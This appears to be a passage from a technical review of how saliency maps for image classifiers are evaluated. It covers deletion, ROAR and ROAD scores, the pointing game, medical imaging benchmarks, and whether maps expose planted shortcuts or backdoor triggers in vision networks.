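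Another option is adversarial training, which searches for small changes to each training image that make the network do badly, then trains it on the altered images. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that this made maps more stable under random noise on all three datasets they tried. It also reduced accuracy on ten ImageNet classes from 96.3% to 70.8% and worsened another measure, relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. This ratio may have risen partly because adversarial training is designed to make the scores change less.

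Blurring the network's early internal patterns during adversarial training restored some of the lost output stability, but accuracy on the ImageNet classes fell further, to 66.6%. In one study, 65 graduate students rated their trust in the model's classifications on a scale of 1 to 5. Their average rating was 2.02 with maps from ordinary networks and 3.14 with maps from networks trained with blurring. The networks trained with blurring were about ten percentage points less accurate on the study's two datasets.

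Averaging maps over separately trained networks is the most direct way to reduce variation between training runs. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging over 50 improves the signal-to-noise ratio about sevenfold, which would raise the ratio for the ResNet-18 gradient from 0.59 to about 4.2. This requires 50 training runs, and Woerl and colleagues note that the average still depends on the chosen architecture and training settings.

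The average map also doesn't describe any particular network. If half the networks recognise dogs by the face and half by the tail, the average highlights both, though no network uses both. This is useful to a biologist who wants to know which features can identify a dog. It could be harmful for a hospital checking the one classifier it has installed. If only that classifier relies on a mark in the corner of the X-ray, averaging its map with 49 others would almost erase the mark.

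## Scoring maps by removing pixels and by marking objects

Even a perfectly stable map can highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers check for this in two main ways. They remove the highlighted pixels and measure how the classifier's output changes, or they compare the highlighted area with an outline that a person drew around the object. Removing pixels tests faithfulness, with some complications. Comparing the map with an outline is closer to a test of plausibility, although people often take a good match as evidence that the classifier relies on the object.

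### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose an image has four patches, showing a dog's face, its tail, some grass and some sky, and a saliency map ranks them in that order. A deletion test replaces the patches one at a time with a filler, such as grey, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and records the classifier's score for "dog" after each replacement. The table compares the map's order with its reverse.

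| Order of removal | Start | 1 gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | 4 gone | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, tail, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Sky, grass, tail, face | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.66 |

The area under the curve is the average of the midpoints between neighbouring scores. For the first row, this is (0.75 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.15)/4 = 0.40. A smaller area is better because it means the score falls quickly when the top-ranked patches are removed.

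An insertion test measures whether the top-ranked patches are sufficient for the score, whereas deletion measures whether they are necessary. It starts with only filler and restores the patches from highest attribution to lowest, so a larger area is better. The table already contains the scores needed. The face alone, which remains after removing the sky, grass and tail, scores 0.5, and the face and tail together score 0.8. The full curve is 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, with an area of 0.66. If both tests use the same filler, the insertion curve is the curve from deleting patches from lowest attribution to highest, read backwards.

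Both tests use only the order of the patches. Attributions of 100, 3, 2 and 1 get the same result as 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a good area is no evidence that their sizes are right. An area also means little without a comparison, usually with a random order, because some classifiers lose confidence quickly whatever the order.

### Unnatural images and retraining

As with occlusion, the score may also fall simply because the altered image looks unnatural. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly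 because they looked unnatural.

Their remedy was remove and retrain (ROAR). They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on the altered images. The more accuracy falls, the better the method that produced the maps scores. They used ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of food photographs, with a random ranking and an edge detector as controls.

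Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad didn't help. But VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them far outperformed both controls.

ROAR judges a map of one network by the accuracy of another, so these results don't show that gradient maps are unfaithful to the networks they explain. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their faces, and a map correctly marks the faces. If someone removes the faces from every image, a new network can learn to use the tails, and accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can have this effect, which is partly why they measure accuracy at several percentages of pixels removed.

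Hooker and colleagues found a similar problem with the artificial dataset they used to validate ROAR. Each example has 16 features, of which four determine the label and twelve are noise. When they removed the noise features first without retraining the linear model, its accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held up until they reached the four informative features. They conclude that deletion without retraining gives a good score to the worst possible ranking.

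But by their formula, all 16 features share a source of noise, so the best linear model uses the twelve uninformative features to cancel noise in the other four. The twelve are suppressors, like the weather in Haufe and colleagues' example. Deletion correctly showed that the trained model depended on them. ROAR tests the data instead, and it correctly showed that a new model could do without them, though only because the four informative features are enough to cancel the noise among themselves. A scientist looking for features that predict a disease might therefore prefer ROAR, but a hospital checking its one installed classifier should not.

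### The advantage of blurry maps

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the highlighted area. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. A network can't infer a missing head, but it can infer most of what a scattered missing pixel contained because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

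*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an extreme case on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. When pixels were removed according to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better than either, and slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that this small advantage came from Grad-CAM's smoothness, and it disappeared when they smoothed their own maps.

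Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a map without any access to the model or the data can often improve its ROAR score. They traced the improvement to a bias towards blurry masks, which they observed on three datasets. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, such processing can't add information about the classifier, so a higher score alone is no evidence that a method extracts more information from the classifier. The higher score may still be deserved, because blurring can average out noise and so rank pixels better.

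### Hiding the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR: the shape of the hole left by the removed pixels can reveal the class. For example, if the label is "left" or "right" depending on where an object is, a good map highlights the object, and removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can infer the label from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the map a low score.

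To measure this leak, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They describe the leak with mutual information, I(A; B), the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If x′ is the altered image, M the mask and C the class, then

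I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is supposed to measure only the first term on the right, the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known. The second term is the information the mask gives by itself, and the third is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known. A single-colour filler makes the mask readable from the image, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full. If the filler hides the mask well, the last two terms almost cancel.

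Their method, remove and debias (ROAD), therefore replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Because some neighbours may be missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the pattern. The filled images look natural enough that ROAD doesn't require retraining.

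Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods under different versions of the test and calculated how well the rankings agreed:

| Rankings compared | Single-colour filler | Interpolated filler |
|---|---|---|
| Removing highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Removing highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
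| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a single colour, the order of removal completely changed which methods scored well. Among four variants of integrated gradients, for example, the SmoothGrad variant was best when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first and worst when the highest-ranked were. When the pixels were filled by interpolation, it was best in both orders. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

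Tests may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. Song and colleagues found that ROAD also gives blurry masks better scores. This is probably because interpolation restores scattered pixels almost perfectly, so removing them hardly changes the image. With a correlation of about 0.6, the tests also still disagree a good deal. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

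### Fillers and random controls in medical images

In a vision transformer, blocking attention to a patch removes it more cleanly than filling it in, because the patch then takes no part in the computation. Poolpol and colleagues compared this attention masking with three fillers in their 2026 study of breast MRI. Their transformer classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and they ran deletion tests on 116 scans. The methods they tested included gradient attention rollout, which adds gradients to attention rollout to make it specific to a class, and HiResCAM, a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. The table gives the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better.

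| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The best method beats a random order by only 0.009 with black filler, while the best methods beat it by 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random with black filler. The "black" and "white" values were far outside the range of any test scan, so removing almost any patch disrupted the classifier's output. The top two methods also switch order depending on the filler, though the differences between them are within the margin of error.

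Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, for a fairer comparison with attention rollout, which doesn't use the class. Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random and worse than attention rollout's 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using the class. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the study covers a single task and network, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere.

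Some maps score worse than a random order of pixels. On chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how the classifier's output recovered as more of the image became visible. The area under the recovery curve was 0.683 for a random mask, 0.594 for Grad-CAM and 0.735 for a version of integrated gradients. The likely reason for Grad-CAM's low score is a bias opposite to the one in ROAR. Scattered pixels preserve the general look of an X-ray, while a compact blob shows one region in full and hides the rest. The paper advises caution with this score because it conflicted with a related score and with how focused the maps looked.

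The filler matters less when the removed area is small. *AnswerMap* (2026) tested maps for recent models that answer questions about images by greying out the eighth of each image that a map scored highest. For questions about text in photographs, this changed 48.8% of previously correct answers with an occlusion map and 18.8% with an attention map, compared with 8.2% for a random region. Blurring the same areas instead changed 49.0%, 19.3% and 8.7%.

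### The pointing game and energy inside the object

Scoring a map against a marked object doesn't require altering the image. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside the object's outline, or inside a box around it, and a method's score is its share of hits. The energy version adds up the attributions inside the outline and divides the sum by the total for the image. If an object covers 18% of an image, a uniform map scores 0.18.

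Both scores count highlighting the object as correct. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that annotations record where the object is, which may not be where the classifier finds its evidence. If a classifier recognises trains by their rails, a faithful map that highlights the rails gets no credit, while a method that outlines the train regardless of the classifier gets a perfect score. Researchers know what a map should highlight when they plant a cue in the training data, but they don't know this for ordinary photographs.

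Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps with radiologists' markings in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Nature Machine Intelligence). One group of radiologists outlined the abnormalities on chest X-rays, and a second group marked the same images to show how closely experts agree. The team tested seven methods on several networks, using the pointing game and the overlap between the highlighted and outlined areas. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, and its maps matched the outlines better when the classifier was more confident.

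This is a good reason for a clinician not to use such a map to locate an abnormality. But a developer can't tell from this what went wrong, because the classifier may have relied on something else in the X-ray, or it may have relied on the abnormality and the map failed to show that.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark in August 2026 that shows how much results depend on the details of the score. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects, and ran the pointing game with a box around each outline. The boxes were so large that a randomly chosen pixel scored about 0.61. The table shows two methods on four of the networks.

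| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, peak inside box | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| VarGrad, peak inside box | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM, energy inside outline | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| VarGrad, energy inside outline | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B means only that its brightest pixel always fell inside a large box in the middle of the picture. About half of its energy was outside the object. The team measured the share of energy on the object for only six of the 13 methods, and none exceeded 0.60 in any network. By this measure, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

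EfficientViT is a transformer with linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention. On this model, Grad-CAM scored below chance in the pointing game and only slightly above chance on the energy measure. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the way linear attention mixes information from the whole image into every location. In a check on 20 images, they found that the strength of EfficientViT's final-layer features varied about half as much across the image as in Swin-B.

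Rankings of methods by the pointing game had an average correlation of only 0.35 between networks, and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Some of this instability arises because eight of the 11 methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92, so small differences decided their order. The networks also ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and the benchmark can't separate the effect of a network's design from that of its size. Even so, a method's good score on ResNet-50 gives a developer little assurance that it will do well on a transformer.

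### Mammograms, with and without a classifier

Chance levels need even more care in medicine, where lesions are small and vary in size. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, whose white tissue can hide them. The study used 1,345 mammogram views with malignant lesions, three convolutional networks, and maps from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. A peak within 5 mm of the lesion counted as a hit. For energy, Jaheen used a ratio that allows for the size of the lesion:

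energy lift = log₂(average attribution per pixel in the lesion / average attribution per pixel in the rest of the breast)

Energy lift is measured in bits. A uniform map scores 0, and each additional bit means the ratio doubles. Grad-CAM hit 58% of lesions in non-dense breasts but only 44% in dense ones, where its energy lift was also 0.86 bits lower.

Much of the gap reflected differences in lesion type. Dense breasts more often had calcifications, clusters of tiny specks on which the maps scored 1.81 bits lower than on solid lumps. After adjustment for lesion type, size and other differences, Grad-CAM's gap shrank to 0.15 bits and was no longer significant. The gap for occlusion shrank from 1.27 to 0.56 bits and remained significant, but it came mostly from one of the three networks. It was also no longer significant when Jaheen adjusted each method separately. The adjustment may also remove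 part of a real effect, because density influences which lesions radiologists detect.

Jaheen used three controls to find out where the unadjusted gaps came from:

- **No classifier.** Subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one produces a map of small bright spots. This map also scored lower in dense breasts, by 0.44 bits, simply because lesions stand out less there. All three saliency methods had larger gaps than that, but after correction for multiple tests, only the excess for occlusion (0.83 bits) was significant.
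- **Random weights.** When random numbers replaced the learned weights, the gap disappeared for Grad-CAM, and for integrated gradients on the one network tested. The gap therefore depends on what the networks learned. This control is weaker than it looks, however, because maps from a random network may miss the lesions in both groups and so leave no gap to measure.
- **Reliance on the lesion.** Jaheen filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the score with the drop from filling in similar regions elsewhere. The classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so a map that highlights other tissue there may be accurate.

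All the images came from one collection of digitised films, and a radiologist had already found a lesion in every one. The results therefore provide little evidence about screening, where some cancers are completely hidden.

### Where the scores agree and conflict

Scores agree best when they are computed in mostly the same way. ROAD gives nearly the same ranking with and without retraining, and in the breast MRI study the same two methods scored best on both deletion and insertion. Scores that are computed differently can also all show a severe failure, such as Grad-CAM's on linear attention.

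Stability often conflicts with localisation. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, attention rollout had the best (lowest) max-sensitivity, 0.09 on ViT-B/16, but its peak landed in the box only 64% of the time, barely above chance. VarGrad, which did well in ROAR, had a max-sensitivity of 0.61 on ResNet-50 and 73.5 on Swin-B. Grad-CAM++, a Grad-CAM variant that divides by a quantity that can approach zero, scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few images can dominate these averages. When the team repeated the Grad-CAM++ test on 100 images, the median was 2.0, the mean 18.1 and the worst value 523. Using a different implementation of ordinary Grad-CAM also changed its score on ViT-B/16 from 1.94 to 0.27.

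Other conflicts come from scores that measure very little. Nishankar and colleagues also calculated faithfulness correlation, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of those pixels' attributions. The average was between −0.07 and 0.09 for every method and network, and a statistical test found no difference between methods. Each removal affected 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and each correlation used 20 removals, down from the software's default of 100 to save computation. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, almost exactly the spread the team found between images.

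Some scores would conflict even if they were measured perfectly, because they measure different things. One example may be Binder and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation does well when researchers cover pixels and badly when they randomise weights. The mammography study contains a clearer example. In Jaheen's ROAD-based test, removing the most salient pixels first lowered the classifier's score more than removing the least salient first in 94 to 99% of views. Yet Grad-CAM's peak missed the lesion in almost half of the views. Both results can be correct if the classifiers relied partly on tissue outside the lesion. The maps would then help a developer check the classifier but mislead a radiologist looking for the lesion.

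## Whether maps reveal a planted shortcut

When a map misses the lesion in a mammogram, researchers can't tell from the lesion's outline alone whether the map is wrong or the classifier relied on something else. They can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut in the training images, such as a hospital's tag on every X-ray of one class. They then confirm that the trained classifier depends on the tag and check whether its maps mark it.

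### Making sure that the classifier uses the cue

If a tag is added to every image of one class, the classifier may still ignore it and rely on the bones. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) addresses this by reassigning the labels at random in a two-class task, which makes the original content of the images less useful, and then adding a cue that matches the new labels. If every label has an even chance of changing, the original content predicts nothing, and any accuracy above 50% on new images must come from the cue.

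Another option is to test the trained classifier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) do this with a spurious score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take images that the classifier doesn't already assign to the tag's class, add the tag, and measure the share it now assigns to that class. They treat a classifier as dependent on the tag if this score is above 85%, and as normal if it is below 10% for every cue and class they test.

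The score measures the effect of adding a whole tag, so a gradient map that leaves the tag dark could still correctly show that small changes to the tag's pixels have little effect on the classifier's output.

### When the tester knows what to look for

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests. A network trained on these pictures could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

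They used structural similarity to compare the maps from 15 methods with two ideal maps. One ideal map marked the whole background evenly and left the animal unmarked. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, while VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The other ideal map was the method's own map of the empty background, with the animal's area blanked out. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against that one. VarGrad scored highest, probably because it marks a few parts of a background strongly rather than all of it evenly.

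The team concludes that the maps identify the background shortcut, but the higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem. An edge detector traces the same bamboo stalks with or without a dog in front of them, so it should also score well on the second comparison. The team calibrated its scores against random noise, which is a much easier baseline to beat than an edge detector.

The maps did not help find wrong labels. The team mislabelled 10% of the training images and compared the maps of those images with maps from a network that had learned the correct labels. Similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods.

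The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the classifier's answers and its maps, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
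| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with the background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With gradients or SmoothGrad, testers became more doubtful about the classifier with the shortcut, but some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the normal classifier's. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but they rejected this classifier less firmly than the one with wrong labels, which they judged overwhelmingly by its answers.

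### When nobody suspects the shortcut

The researchers knew about the sky and the bamboo, so they could compute maps for images that contained them. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that showing people only images with the bug assumes that someone has already picked the right images.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues was designed around this problem. Its example is an engineer who receives a classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. If her test images have no tags, she has to notice something odd in the maps of ordinary X-rays. The team planted a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They then compared maps from classifiers with and without the shortcut. These are the similarities for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task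 was to estimate the child's stage of bone growth:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut classifier on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal classifier on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal classifiers on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

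The maps marked the tag almost as well when the classifier ignored it (the lower row) as when the classifier relied on it (the top row). On the dog photographs, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude much about whether the classifier uses it.

The bottom row represents the engineer's situation. The team concludes from it that the maps give no warning. That is fair for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed. The other three values are harder to interpret because, by the team's own rule of thumb, they indicate only weak similarity. Those maps did differ, but so do the maps of two normal networks from separate training runs. Without measuring that normal variation, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the shortcut. For the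 blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some participants knew about the possible shortcuts and the others didn't. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested a concept method, which measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user defines, and a method that finds the most influential training images. The median ratings, on the same five-point scale, were:

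| Participants and classifier | No explanation | SmoothGrad | Concept method | Influential images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, normal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Uninformed, shortcut | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Informed, normal | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Informed, shortcut | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the classifier with the shortcut from 4 to 3, whether or not people knew what to look for. A 3 is only the middle of the scale, but it might prompt someone to investigate. Only informed people with the concept method rated the classifier as low as 2. I wouldn't give much weight to one-point differences, since informed people without an explanation preferred the classifier with the shortcut to the normal one.

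Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps can contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to see. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without on pictures of simple shapes, then trained another program to tell from a single heatmap whether the network had been trained with the shortcut. On heatmaps from networks it hadn't seen, the program was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even when the image didn't contain the shortcut, with 84 to 90% accuracy if the image belonged to the class that the shortcut normally accompanied.

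So the heatmaps contained the information. But the program had learned from the heatmaps of 70 other networks with exactly the same shortcut, and the engineer has no such examples to learn from.

A small experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is more promising. Its classifier learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". On images with the square, the brightest point fell on that corner in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On images without it, the brightest point still fell there in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. Almost anyone would be suspicious of maps that highlight an empty corner in nine out of ten images. However, the square was always in the same place. If a tag's position varied, there would be no particular empty spot to highlight in images without it.

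### Twenty-four flawed networks

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested a wider range of flaws. They collected 24 flawed ResNet-50 networks and compared their maps with those of 12 normal networks, which differed from one another only in their random starting point. For each image, they divided the average distance between the flawed network's map and the normal maps by the average distance among the normal maps. A method counted as detecting a flawed network if that network's average ratio over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than every normal network's.

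This design supplies the comparison missing from the tag experiment, because it accounts for the variation between normal training runs. All the methods detected networks whose accuracy had dropped sharply, such as those trained on very noisy images, but ordinary testing would also reveal those. The table shows how many networks with subtler flaws each method detected.

| Flaw | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
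|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (a planted trigger that changes the answer) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Class number printed on some or all training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They also tested whether the ratio was higher for images that set off the flaw than for ordinary images. When they compared one image containing a backdoor trigger with one that didn't, the image with the trigger had the higher ratio at least 94% of the time for all four methods. For the printed numbers, integrated gradients was correct 77 to 85% of the time on three of the four networks, while Grad-CAM was close to chance on all of them.

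Backdoors were therefore easy to find with triggered images and often impossible to find without them, which is the same problem the engineer faces. Even the success with triggered images may owe little to the maps, because the trigger changes the flawed network's prediction, and anyone comparing the predictions would have noticed. Each map explains the class its own network predicted, so the flawed and normal networks' maps were explaining different classes.

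Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the tests easy, so they put more weight on failures than on passes. I think that is right for the reported numbers, but it seems harsh to count it as a failure when a saliency map doesn't reveal that a network was trained without images of backpacks.

### Sixteen methods against a blank map

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, used backdoors, which they call trojans, in a larger comparison of methods. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs, one in 3,000 of which had a small picture pasted on it and a false label. A smiley face, for instance, made the network classify a photograph as "bullfrog". Each of the four pasted pictures produced its false label at least 85% of the time, while the network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

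They then used 16 methods to compute maps for 100 images with these patches. They scored each map by its L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences over all pixels, from an ideal map that was 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time. But most almost never beat a blank map, and only occlusion did so frequently.

A map can mark the patch clearly and still lose to a blank map on L1 distance. The patch covers 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 of the image's 50,176. A blank map is wrong by 1 on each of those pixels and right on the other 46,080, so its distance is 4,096. A map with the value 0.5 on the patch and 0.05 elsewhere marks the patch ten times as strongly as the rest, but its distance is larger, at 4,096 × 0.5 + 46,080 × 0.05 = 4,352.

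In general, a map scores better than a blank one only if its attributions on the patch add up to more than the absolute attributions everywhere else. For a map without negative values, this means more than half the total has to fall on the patch, which covers 8% of the image. If a map falls short of this, making it fainter improves its score, and the score is highest when the map is completely blank.

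Casper and colleagues partly concede the point. They note that a map can alert a person to the trigger without covering it exactly. They also object that a blank map is a weak baseline, since highlighting only a single pixel of the patch would beat it. That is true, but no real method highlights only a single pixel, and the score mostly penalises faint noise in the rest of the image.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, a later version of the paper, replaced the distance with the correlation between the two maps. A blank map has no variation, so it drops out of the comparison. The results for two networks were still poor. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

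So the blank-map result comes mostly from how the maps were scored, but the scoring doesn't explain the weak performance. Occlusion had an advantage because it measures the effect of covering a compact patch, and the trigger was a compact patch. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion can work poorly for very small or large features and for combinations of features.

### Real shortcuts that maps have exposed

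The best argument for saliency maps is that they have found shortcuts nobody planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers that recognised horses very well. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the horse and rider for one classifier, a deep network. They highlighted the bottom left corner for the other, an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a tag naming the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

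The researchers also cut the tag out of horse pictures, which made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident but hardly changed the deep network's answer. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

They also built a tool, SpRAy, that groups similar maps from a whole dataset into clusters. With it, they found that the deep network used a shortcut too. The network needed square images, so software padded the borders of the photographs, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the padding. The team had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

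Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the story of the tag in a controlled experiment. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

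All five methods, including LRP with the settings used for the horses, gave watermarked areas about twice the average attribution, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this measure, while the watermark's role in training, as a useful clue or merely a common decoration, explained 2 to 3%. Reversing how the computer encodes brightness leaves the picture unchanged, but it made several methods give a watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark.

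These maps may not be wrong about what affects the output. Networks that had never seen a watermark did worse on watermarked images, scoring 0.85 to 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the watermark really did disturb them. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the attributions, which might have helped to separate a clue from a nuisance. Still, someone looking for a shortcut needs to know whether the network learned to treat the watermark as evidence of a dog, and a bright watermark on the map is almost useless for that. (For some methods, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions can be no better than guessing at questions of this kind.)

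None of this undermines the discovery about the horses, because cutting and pasting the tag established it independently of the map. The map highlighted the tag as a possible shortcut, but it would probably have highlighted some features the model didn't use too, and only the experiment could show which ones mattered to the model.

### Whether looking at the images would do as well

Casper argues that people could find the same shortcuts without maps, by examining test images and how the model responds to them. A map can highlight a trigger only in an image that contains it, and anyone who has that image can look for the trigger themselves.

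This is correct in principle for visible cues. Anyone looking through the horse pictures could have spotted the tags, and comparing the classifier's scores with and without them would have exposed the problem. In practice, people had used the collection for years without doing so. Looking at the photographs also couldn't have shown that one classifier relied on the tag and the other didn't. The aeroplane padding wasn't in the original photographs, because the software added it later.

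The 200-person study is a rough test of the argument because one group saw only the classifier's predictions. Uninformed people in that group gave the classifier with the shortcut a median rating of 4, compared with 3 for those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps helped a little, but showing people influential training images also led to a median of 3. A fairer test would give two groups of developers the same number of hours with an unfamiliar classifier and provide maps to only one group.

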